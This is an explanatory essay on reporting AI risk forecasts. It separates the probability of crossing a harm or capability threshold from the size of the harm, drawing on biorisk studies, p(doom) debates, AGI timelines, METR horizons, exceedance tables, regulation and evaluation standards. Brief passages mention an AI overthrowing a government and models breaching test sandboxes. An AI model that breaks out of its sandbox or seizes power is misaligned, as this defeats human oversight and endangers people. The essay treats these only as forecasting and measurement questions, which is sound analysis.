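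Inside Telecom's *AI Could Be Behind the Next Deadly Pandemic* goes further, reporting that AI tools "now allow non-experts to engineer deadly pandemics" and omitting both the threshold and the condition. Even the abstract of the study itself, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, is slightly imprecise. It describes an epidemic "that causes 100,000 deaths", which makes the minimum toll sound like the expected one.

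The experts also forecast the effect of safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median forecast for the annual risk of an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 1.25%. With protections against misuse of the models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, it fell to 0.4%. The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as close to the original 0.3%, but the comparison covers only the chance of passing 100,000 deaths, not how far the toll might exceed that number. Safeguards that stop most attackers might still miss the most skilled ones, who could cause the worst epidemics.

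### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, defended such forecasts in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, arguing that policy disagreements are much harder to discuss without a reference set of probabilities. The tournament's two thresholds support his argument because they helped identify where the groups disagreed about AI, even though nobody could show which group was right.

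Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that these probabilities have no adequate basis. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past event closely resembles extinction by AI. Asteroids are a rare exception among existential risks. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and worked out how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the chance of an impact above almost any size. For AI, there is no record of small cases and no theory that connects them to large ones.

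That leaves personal judgment, which varies enormously. A quarter of the AI experts in the tournament put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower. Participants had months to persuade each other, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They also acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited when events are rare or unprecedented.

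A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster can accurately estimate the probability of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that reliably showing which forecaster is better would take around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. A forecaster who gives a 1% probability to a catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance could therefore have an excellent record and still overstate the expected deaths by a factor of 10,000.

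They also worry about policymakers multiplying an unreliable probability by an enormous harm. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, even a tiny chance of it outweighs every other concern. If it counts as a finite loss of billions of lives, a 1% chance would still justify drastic measures, including a halt to AI development. Any error in the probability causes a proportional error in the expected harm, so accuracy matters more when the possible disaster is larger, though it is no easier to achieve.

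A probability of doom can also mislead when it doesn't specify what doom means. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. The difference might be partly because they mean different things by doom.

Later evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about identifying the best forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that superforecasters deserve more trust than AI experts, but the evidence for that now looks weaker. In the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*,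 the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and both had underestimated AI progress.

The criticism is a persuasive reason not to base a policy on the difference between 0.4% and 3%. It gives less support to Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to restricting AI development. They think restrictions would probably increase existential risk, but as one reader replied under their essay, if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident about how a restriction would change it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be beneficial even if the risk were negligible, and the same reader asked for policies that would also work if the risk were high.

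### Belief, plausibility and the missing size

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes keeping the estimated probability of disaster and also assessing how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The proposal draws on evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that treats ignorance separately from chance.

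Lohn explains belief and plausibility with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. *Belief* in a star is 1/6, the share of outcomes that the evidence definitely supports. *Plausibility* is 4/6, the share that the evidence doesn't rule out, because all three unseen sides could have stars. The probability of a star, judging only by the sides you have seen, is 1/3.

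An expert's view of a catastrophe can take the same form, with a weight C for the evidence that it will happen, N for the evidence that it won't, and I for ignorance. The three weights add up to one. Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N). The table shows these values for the die and for two experts who both put the chance of catastrophe at 25%.

| | C, N, I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
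|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with almost no evidence | 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Two experts might both put the chance of AI catastrophe at 25%. One has weighed the evidence and found it three to one against catastrophe. The other has hardly any evidence and would probably change the estimate after learning a little more. A government might prepare for disaster in the first case and fund research in the second, but it could not tell the cases apart from the percentage alone.

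The figure of 25% comes from an earlier study, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1%. Lohn shows that the two groups could in theory have the same Belief, 0.05%, and differ only in how much evidence they see against catastrophe. Their arguments suggest that they differed on both, but nobody had asked them the questions needed to confirm this.

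Combining experts' views is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% confident of catastrophe and another is 20% confident. If both are unsure how to assign the rest, their combined Belief is 32%. If both instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, the combined Belief falls to 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling conflict between their views. Lohn acknowledges that the results can be strange and that the new quantities are no easier to estimate accurately than probabilities.

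These tools describe the quality of the evidence, but as Lohn uses them, they don't convey magnitude. The brief explicitly sets aside how much destruction counts as existential or catastrophic. The figures in the table would be the same whether "catastrophe" meant a million deaths or the end of humanity. The brief also changes the threshold, applying the concerned group's 25% to "existential catastrophes" in the introduction and to extinction later.

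Lohn also suggests that superforecasters who gave extinction a 0.38% chance presumably had much lower confidence in "catastrophe". Lohn's point is that confidence can be lower than probability, but the switch from "extinction" to "catastrophe" is confusing because the same superforecasters gave catastrophe, as the tournament defined it, a higher chance, 2.13%.

Evidence theory could convey something about the size of a catastrophe if analysts applied it to more than one threshold, because it allows evidence to support a range of outcomes without choosing between them. Suppose that 5% of the weight supports a catastrophe of unknown size, 1% supports extinction, 34% supports no catastrophe and 60% is ignorance. Belief in a catastrophe, including extinction, is 6%, and Belief in extinction is 1%. The Plausibility of each is 66%, because no evidence suggests that a catastrophe would stop short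 of extinction. Policymakers could then see that most of the evidence for a catastrophe does not indicate how large it would be.

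## Forecasts of when AGI arrives

A forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive gives the chance that AI crosses an ability threshold before some date. The threshold varies even more than in forecasts of catastrophe. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that two researchers announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, while others think today's systems still lack essential abilities.

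On 25 November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

### The lowest of three levels

Legg's scale has three levels, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Artificial superintelligence goes beyond what humans can do.

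The 65% applies only to minimal AGI. An AI at either of the higher levels would also count as minimal AGI, so the chance of reaching either level by the same date is at most 65% and could be close to zero. Legg's earlier comments suggest that it is low. In December 2025, he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, that would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033.

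Legg also told Google DeepMind's podcast that he believes AI will go "far beyond human intelligence". He attached no date or probability to this claim about magnitude. His 65% chance before 2028 applies to minimal AGI, not superintelligence, and the headlines from Digg and The Decoder both kept the word "minimal".

Readers could easily make this mistake, though. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or something else such as consciousness. Legg has also used the term for a higher threshold. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the launch essay of the institute, where Legg is one of three directors, defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. A reader who used that definition for the November forecast would apply the 65% to something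 close to full AGI.

The date of minimal AGI depends on AI's weakest skills, so its strongest may be far past human level by then. Under the test Legg proposes, an AI must pass all the typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to the system must fail to find a weak point after months of searching. An AI that lacks one ordinary skill fails, however good it is at everything else. OpenAI's AI has already solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

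### From 50% to 65% in eleven months

When Legg gave the earlier forecast in December 2025, the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 was 50%. A rise of 15 percentage points looks modest, but nearly half the time had passed without minimal AGI arriving. If its chance of arriving had been the same each month, the probability for the remaining 13 months would have dropped to about 31%. Getting to 65% instead takes a monthly chance almost three times as high. (A forecaster who had always expected it towards the end of 2027 would have had less to revise.)

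Legg therefore seems to have changed his mind about the timing more than the difference between the two percentages shows. The threshold is still minimal AGI, so the higher probability doesn't mean that he expects a more capable machine.

### Seven forecasts and their thresholds

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, uses AGI to mean the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes the demanding test he proposes, which is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Most people would fail that test, so an AI could qualify as minimal AGI and still fail it.

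In October 2026, Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, down from three to five in June. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that he also said in June that AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times as fast. If that means ten times the change in a tenth of the time, each year would bring a hundred times as much change. The earlier arrival date doesn't affect his estimate of AGI's impact.

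The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, he hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress. The two guests disagreed about the chance of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months. The table uses figures from the introduction to that episode, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, and a forecast by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano from Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

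| Forecaster | Threshold | Probability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% | before 2028 |
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | none given | late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Patel | At least as good as the best human experts in every field | none given | by 2030 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | 1 in 3, if nobody slows AI down | within a year |
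| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that makes AI better than any human expert | over 50% | before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same intelligence explosion | about 20% | before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 50% (median) | by 2040 |

Christiano's forecast is more dramatic than Legg's, even though Legg's probability is almost twice as high. The two cover nearly the same period, but Christiano's is about an AI that could overthrow a government, while Legg's is about one that can do ordinary cognitive tasks, a far lower threshold. If an AI that could overthrow a government would also pass Legg's test, Christiano's probability of minimal AGI must be at least a third and is probably much higher.

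### Which disagreements are real

Part of the spread in the table comes from different terms for similar capabilities. In Patel's subtitle, "superintelligence" means AI that matches the best experts in every field, which would be close to full AGI on Legg's scale. Patel's usage is defensible, since no human is the best in every field, but comparing "AGI" in one forecast with "superintelligence" in the other makes the gap look larger than it is.

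Legg's headline date is earlier than Hassabis's because minimal AGI is an easier threshold. They do seem to disagree about something like full AGI, which Legg's estimates put in late 2030 at the earliest if minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027. That is at least a year later than Hassabis expects. Legg may have shortened the gap between the two levels since December 2025, in which case they could now agree.

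Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree most clearly, because they gave different probabilities for the same event. Their disagreement is somewhat larger than the table shows. In the discussion, Erdil gave 10–20% over the next three years, but the introduction lists this as "around 20%" before 2029, which is only about two years away. If the chance is the same each month, Erdil's range comes to roughly 7–14% before 2029.

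Erdil gives a substantial chance of an intelligence explosion within three years, so somebody who read only his "2040" forecast might wrongly think he sees no urgency. Patel reports that both guests thought either probability was high enough to require a serious plan.

Patel's and Erdil's forecasts are harder to compare because "full automation" may include physical work, which robots could take over years after AI matches every expert. At least some of the disagreement is real, since Patel's date depends on the rapid acceleration that Erdil doubts.

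### How far past the threshold

Estimating how far AI will go beyond minimal AGI also requires a claim about how fast it will improve after that point. Erdil's example of an intelligence explosion is ten years of progress in six months, or 20 times the normal pace.

Two forecasters might both think minimal AGI will arrive either at the start of 2028 or much later. The first gives the 2028 date a 65% chance and expects progress to continue at today's pace, which would put AI half a year's progress past the threshold by the middle of 2028. The second gives that date only a 20% chance but expects an explosion in progress to follow, which would put AI past the threshold by ten years of progress at today's pace. Multiplying each probability by the distance gives an expected overshoot of about 0.3 years for the first forecaster and 2 years for the second, so the second expects about six times as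 much progress beyond minimal AGI despite thinking the early date is less likely.

Legg's estimate of three to six years between minimal and full AGI is also a claim about how fast AI will progress. If AI progressed twice as fast as Legg assumed, the gap would be 18 months to three years.

The main reason to expect fast progress is that AI could take over AI research. Patel argues that this research suits AI better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want new concepts and theories, whereas AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, which they can test by experiment. An AI that tirelessly tries combinations of known ideas could therefore be extremely useful even if it never invents a new field. According to figures from Anthropic that Patel quotes, Claude already led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in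 August 2026, up from under 1% in February. METR also found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Kokotajlo expects faster research to remove the remaining weaknesses, such as the large amounts of data that models need to learn something new. The AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", and there is no obvious reason for progress to stop there.

Progress may be slower if limited computing power and data hold back improvements in software. Erdil argues that an explosion requires AI to keep getting far more research out of the same computing power and roughly the same data, through many successive tenfold gains, and that the evidence for this is too weak. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, expected limits on computing power to slow progress somewhat, after the computing power used to train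 leading models had grown at least 10,000-fold since 2019. They also warned that training models to carry out long sequences of actions might have given a one-time boost, though they thought it more likely to speed up the trend. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel himself says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models still lack basic learning abilities, and that this makes them less productive at work.

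Patel replies to Ord that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions. This is a strong answer for research whose results a computer can check, but it is weaker against Erdil, because testing a new training method takes computing power, and AI could produce ideas much faster than available chips can test them.

### An infinite time horizon

People can also confuse arrival with magnitude when they use METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues point out that if an AGI succeeded at least half the time on every task that human experts can complete, however long, its 50% horizon would be infinite. On a chart of horizons, the trend would have to become vertical at the date of AGI.

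A vertical line represents an infinite horizon, which the paper cautions "does not mean an arbitrarily capable AI". It means only that the AI can complete tasks of any length. A model that completes 55% of tasks, whether they take a person a minute or a decade, has an infinite 50% horizon. It has no 80% horizon, because it never succeeds that often. If its success rate fell six percentage points to 49% at every length, it would have no 50% horizon either.

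The programming blog emptysqua.re quotes the paper's passage in full, including the caution, and calls it startling. The blogger then wonders what will happen to software design if horizons keep growing, or if a superintelligence can hold an entire system in its mind. A hurried reader could easily connect an infinite horizon with superintelligence, though the post doesn't claim that the first implies the second.

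### One parameter, 22 years

Forecasts that extend the horizon trend depend heavily on how fast the horizon grows. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, horizons start at 39 minutes, the figure for OpenAI's o1, and double every 218 days. They would then reach a month of human work about 4.8 years after o1's release. If METR had overestimated o1's horizon by a factor of two, that date would be only 0.6 years later, but if each doubling took twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

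The date becomes even more sensitive if the doublings speed up, as they must if the horizon is ever to become infinite. Thomas Kwa of METR notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing one parameter for this acceleration moves the predicted arrival of the first "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace a company's programmers, from 2028 to 2050. Kwa adds that there is little data on what the parameter should be.

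A simplified calculation shows why it has such a large effect. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, and each one after that is shorter, taking a fixed fraction r of the time the previous one took. All the doublings together then take 3.6/(1 − r) months.

| Change from one doubling to the next | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 3 years |
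| 5% shorter | 6 years |
| 2% shorter | 15 years |
| no change | never |

More measurements will take a long time to show which case is right. Four more doublings would take about 13.4 months if each were 5% shorter than the last, and 14.0 months if each were 2% shorter. The two forecasts are nine years apart, but after more than a year of new models, they would differ by only about 18 days on when the fourth doubling occurs.

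## How reports could state probability and magnitude separately

Suppose two forecasters each see a 2% chance that a single AI incident will destroy more than $1 billion of property next year. Headlines about the two forecasts would be the same, even if the forecasters disagree about the chance of larger losses. An exceedance table would show that disagreement because it lists the probability of exceeding each of several loss thresholds.

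| Property losses of more than | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| $100 billion | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| Minimum expected loss | $335 million | about $25 million |

To get the last row, subtract each probability from the one above it, which gives the chance that the loss falls between two thresholds. Then count every loss at the bottom of its band. For Forecaster A:

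1.5% × $1 billion + 0.2% × $10 billion + 0.3% × $100 billion = $335 million

The same sum for Forecaster B is $19.5 million + $4.9 million + $1 million, or about $25 million. A's minimum is 13 times as large, and about 90% of it comes from losses above $100 billion. Someone who knew only the 2% would calculate the same minimum expected loss, $20 million, for both forecasters.

B's true expected loss could be well above its minimum. But even if every loss below $100 billion fell at the top of its band, those losses would account for only $244 million of it. Losses above $100 billion would have to average more than $9 trillion for B to match A's minimum.

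An insurer that would pay a fixed $1 billion after any such incident could charge the same premium on either forecast, but a government that has to cover the rest of the damage needs the other rows.

### Harm thresholds in California and the EU

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, uses the same $1 billion threshold. According to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law requires the most advanced AI developers to publish safety frameworks and share their assessments of catastrophic risk. CalMatters reports that large developers must send summaries of certain assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

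According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

A probability based on this definition would give readers only a minimum level of harm. It would cover both an incident that seriously injured 51 people and a pandemic that killed 20 million, so readers could not tell forecasters A and B apart. They couldn't even calculate a minimum number of expected deaths, because every qualifying incident might damage only property. A single threshold makes sense in a law that defines which risks developers must assess, but a developer that estimates the probability could easily add rows for 1,000 and 100,000 deaths.

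The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses tiers of risk. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that following the code is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to develop, release or use a model, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Each company chooses the level of risk it will accept, but the tiers must be measurable, depend on a model's capabilities, and exist before the release decision, according to CSET.

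If a company publishes its capability tiers, readers can place a model between two levels of ability. But they can't tell how many people the model might harm unless the company also publishes its estimates of how that ability would lead to harm. Two companies that both call a risk acceptable may be accepting very different amounts of risk. Setting the tiers before testing at least makes it harder for a company to change them after seeing its results.

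Signatories of the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also accept that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art. If exceedance tables became standard practice in forecasting, companies would have a reason to use them.

### What French voters did with two forecasts

The evidence is mixed on whether readers do better with both a probability and a magnitude. Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, surveyed 2,934 people just before France's presidential election in April 2022. The researchers presented a real forecast from *The Economist* in three formats: each candidate's projected share of the first-round vote, each candidate's chance of reaching the second round, and a description of that chance in words. Participants saw one format, a combination, or none, then guessed the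 vote shares of three candidates and named the two they expected to reach the second round.

People tended to overestimate the vote shares. Compared with people who saw no forecast, those who saw only the projected shares guessed almost 5 percentage points lower for Emmanuel Macron on average, which made their guesses more accurate. Those who saw only the chances guessed about 5 points higher for him, which made their guesses less accurate. Among people who saw both, the two effects cancelled out. The descriptions in words had little effect, and most effects for candidates other than Macron and Marine Le Pen were too small to detect.

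A newspaper that plans to publish only each candidate's chance of winning should therefore add the vote shares. If it plans to publish only the vote shares, adding the chances of winning could make readers' guesses about vote shares worse.

But the combination did best on the other question, which asked people to name the two finalists. Only people who saw both shares and chances did significantly better than the control group, and they also answered faster. When Barnfield and colleagues averaged over all the combinations, shares and chances each helped by about the same amount. They did not test a format that puts probability and size on one scale, as an exceedance table does.

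### How people read a chart of two outcomes

A chart can show size and uncertainty together, but many people look at only one of them. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) analysed the answers of 622 online workers who played a fantasy sports game. Each chart showed the points a team might score with and without a new player. Participants estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player. They also decided whether to pay $1 million in game money for the player, who would improve their chance of a $3.17 million prize.

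People saw four kinds of chart: bars that covered 95% of the outcomes, smooth curves, stacks of dots that each stood for a 5% chance, and animations that showed one possible outcome after another. They underestimated the probability of superiority with all four, by an average of 8.6 percentage points with the dots and 12 to 15 points with the others. Kale and colleagues call this probability an effect size, but it is a kind of crossing probability. People made the same error with basketball forecasts, when they saw a margin and guessed too low a chance of winning.

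Afterwards, 442 participants described their methods clearly enough to be classified. About 62% had judged the distance between the two sets of outcomes without mentioning how widely the outcomes varied, and only 8% said they had taken the variation into account. Distance alone is a poor guide, because a five-point gap is decisive if scores vary by two points but minor if they vary by twenty. Participants also bought players more readily on charts with widely scattered outcomes, where the same probability of superiority produces a larger gap.

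Dots gave the most accurate probability estimates, but smooth curves without a marked average seemed to lead to the best purchase decisions. Marking the averages made little difference to the estimates. The 62% figure is approximate because people may not notice or remember how they read a chart.

Better charts can still help. The experts in Zhang and colleagues' experiments judged treatments more accurately when charts showed how much individual results varied. But if readers need both the probability and the size, printing both numbers is safer than expecting readers to work one out from a chart.

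### A probability for every effect size

*Presenting the Probabilities of Different Effect Sizes* (Suzuki, 2022) proposes that researchers plot the probability that an effect is larger than each possible size, instead of reporting only whether it is statistically significant. The plot amounts to an exceedance table with a row for every size. If the estimated effect follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the plot shows an 84% chance of an effect above 0, a 50% chance of one above 1 and a 2% chance of one above 3. Subtracting one of these probabilities from another gives the chance that the effect falls between two sizes, such as about 48% for an effect between 1 and 3.

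Suzuki tries this on an experiment in Poland about how an opposition group's tactics affect public support for a tax policy that favours the group. Participants rated their support on a 100-point scale. The original study found no significant difference between bombing and occupation, or between occupation and demonstrations. The table is based on Suzuki's averages and intervals, assuming bell curves.

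| Support falls by more than | Bombing instead of occupation | Occupation instead of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 95% | 64% |
| 2 points | 63% | 15% |
| 5 points | 5% | 0.1% |

Calling both results "not significant" obscures a large difference between them. Bombing very probably reduces a group's support, though probably by less than 5 points. The evidence that occupation reduces support at all is weak. A reader who saw only the 95% might imagine a severe backlash, but the 5% in the same column would correct that impression.

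Suzuki prefers the whole curve because people have different reasons to act. One person might accept a 70% chance that a cheap measure works, while another might want 99% for a dangerous one. With a curve like this for Active Site's biology trial, readers would not have had to work out the chances of larger effects from the trial's interval.

Earlier experiments that Suzuki cites found that people read probabilities accurately from such curves and made good decisions with them, even under time pressure. They were worse at judging the average, so a report should state that separately. The curve also depends on the statistical model behind it, which may be wrong even when it gives a 100% chance of an effect.

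### Naming the line and giving the size

A report should state each probability and its threshold in the same sentence. Readers can't guess the threshold when "catastrophe" may mean 51 injured people or the death of a tenth of humanity, about 16 million times as many people. Readers of TIME could not have known that "pandemic" there meant at least 100,000 deaths. The threshold for a test result is the pass mark, and a time horizon should be stated with its success rate.

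Giving the probability of exceeding one threshold is rarely enough when the harm has no obvious upper limit. Superforecasters ranked the risks from AI and nuclear weapons differently for catastrophe than for extinction, so reporting only one of those thresholds would have misled readers about how the risks compare. For harms measured in money or deaths, thresholds a factor of ten apart are a reasonable default.

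Reports should also give the size its own number, in units that readers understand, with an interval. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting effects in their original units as well as in standardised form, with 95% intervals. A range without a confidence level, like METR's for the speed-up at Anthropic, is not enough, because readers can't tell how likely the size is to exceed the upper end.

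### The smallest effect that matters

An effect can be clearly different from zero and still too small to matter, so researchers should declare how small is too small, preferably before they see the data. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) give an example in *JudgeSense*, a study of AI models that judge other models' work. They gave 25 of these judges the same items under two instructions with the same meaning but different wording, and counted how often each judge's two verdicts on an item agreed. A judge sometimes gives different verdicts even when the instructions are identical, so they measured that disagreement too and subtracted it. They declared any remaining loss of agreement below 2 percentage points too small to matter in practice.

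| Judge's task | Average loss of agreement | Different from zero? | Clearly above 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | 5.7 points | Yes | Yes |
| Choose the response people preferred | 4.5 points | Yes | No |
| Choose the more relevant passage | 3.4 points | Yes | No |

A summary that reported only whether the losses differed from zero would have treated all four tasks alike. Bellibatlu and colleagues argue that this question was never very interesting, because two wordings will nearly always produce slightly different verdicts and a large enough study will detect the difference. The average loss on the last two tasks is above 2 points, but the evidence is too weak to establish that the true loss is also above 2. Several of the judges were models from the same company, so their verdicts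 provide less independent evidence than those of unrelated models would.

The choice of a 2-point threshold affects the verdict. Going by the published averages and standard errors, all four losses would pass a threshold of 1 point, but only the loss on coherence would pass one of 5 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues disclose that they set the threshold after they had the first judge's results, so readers can't be sure that the results didn't influence the choice. Giving the verdict at several thresholds would make the choice less important.

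Researchers should also report the smallest effect their study could reliably detect, which may be larger than the smallest effect that matters. Active Site's trial, for example, would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success, so its statistically insignificant result should do little to reassure a government that would worry about a doubling.

### Severity beside frequency

*JudgeSense* also shows that a simple count of errors leaves out their size. When an AI judge changes a coherence rating from 4 to 3, that counts the same as a change from 5 to 1. Ratings matched exactly in a median of 76% of cases, but most mismatches were only one point apart, so the judges were steadier than the 76% suggests.

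A count of sandbox breaches has the same weakness, with more at stake. A lab could publish the share of test runs with any breach, with a breach that exposed private data, and with a breach that damaged another system. These figures would form an exceedance table with grades of severity instead of dollar amounts. OpenAI came close to this when it had experts grade the severity of GPT-5's failures.

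Separate scales don't fully solve the problem, because severity still influenced the likelihoods that weather professionals chose on their warning grid. Laboratories could reduce this influence by using counts for frequency and having different people grade severity.

### What STREAM asks for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society in developing its 28 criteria. The table compares these criteria with the practices above.

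| Good practice | What STREAM asks for |
|---|---|
| Name the threshold | The scores that would suggest a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the developer set them before the test |
| Give two or more thresholds | Not required, though STREAM encourages a plot of all the results |
| Give the size with an interval | The mean or maximum score, with an interval or other measure of uncertainty, and the number of test runs |
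| Declare the smallest effect that matters | Not on the checklist |
| Grade severity beside frequency | Not on the checklist |

STREAM is strongest on thresholds and intervals. In one of its examples, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, while a score of 60% or more is only weak evidence that the model has it, so further tests are needed. This is sensible for an easy test, which a harmless model might pass. But scores of 61% and 95% would lead to the same conclusion, so readers still need the score.

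The maximum score partly measures severity. In another example, a model averages 47.3%, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, and reaches 68.8% in its best run. McCaslin and colleagues think the maximum may deserve extra weight, because a single dangerous answer could do great harm. But the maximum is still a share of the available marks and doesn't show how many people the answer could hurt.

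Other guidelines cover some of what STREAM leaves out. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to decide what counts as a practically important effect before analysing their data. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks them to justify their sample size and report which effects they could have detected. Following these standards will not fix a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer could follow STREAM and still report a badly flawed evaluation, so nobody should use the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

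### Objections to publishing more numbers

Evidence is scarcest for the largest losses, which often matter most. Forecaster A's total depends mainly on the 0.3% chance of losses above $100 billion, and there are no recorded incidents of that size to check it against. If the correct figure were 0.1%, A's minimum expected loss would drop from $335 million to $155 million. It would be better to give a range and label it as a judgement than to omit the row, which would leave readers to make their own assumptions about large losses, usually with less knowledge than the forecaster. A forecaster could also give Belief and Plausibility, the two measures in Lohn's brief on p(doom), for each row.

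*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes a reporting template for tests that find no failures. It includes the exact numbers of trials and failures, an upper limit on the failure rate, and the smallest effect the test could detect. If 1,000 independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures.

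The limit is higher if the trials are not independent. Suppose the 1,000 trials are ten answers to each of 100 prompts. Answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so they provide less information than answers to different prompts. The template's formula for the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of trials, m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 trials are worth only about 180, and the upper limit probably rises above 1%.

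Exact figures can also look more reliable than they are. Forecaster B's 0.001% looks like a measurement, though it could hardly be more than an educated guess. Rounding and ranges help, but replacing the numbers with words probably wouldn't, since writers and readers can mean very different probabilities by a word such as "possible". Research that Suzuki cites found that numbers convey a forecaster's uncertainty more accurately than words do.

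Some results are too sensitive to publish, such as details of a pathogen or of a way around a model's safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave such results out of a report if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body. Probabilities for several levels of harm would usually reveal much less than these details. If a high figure might attract attackers, a company could withhold it on the same terms.

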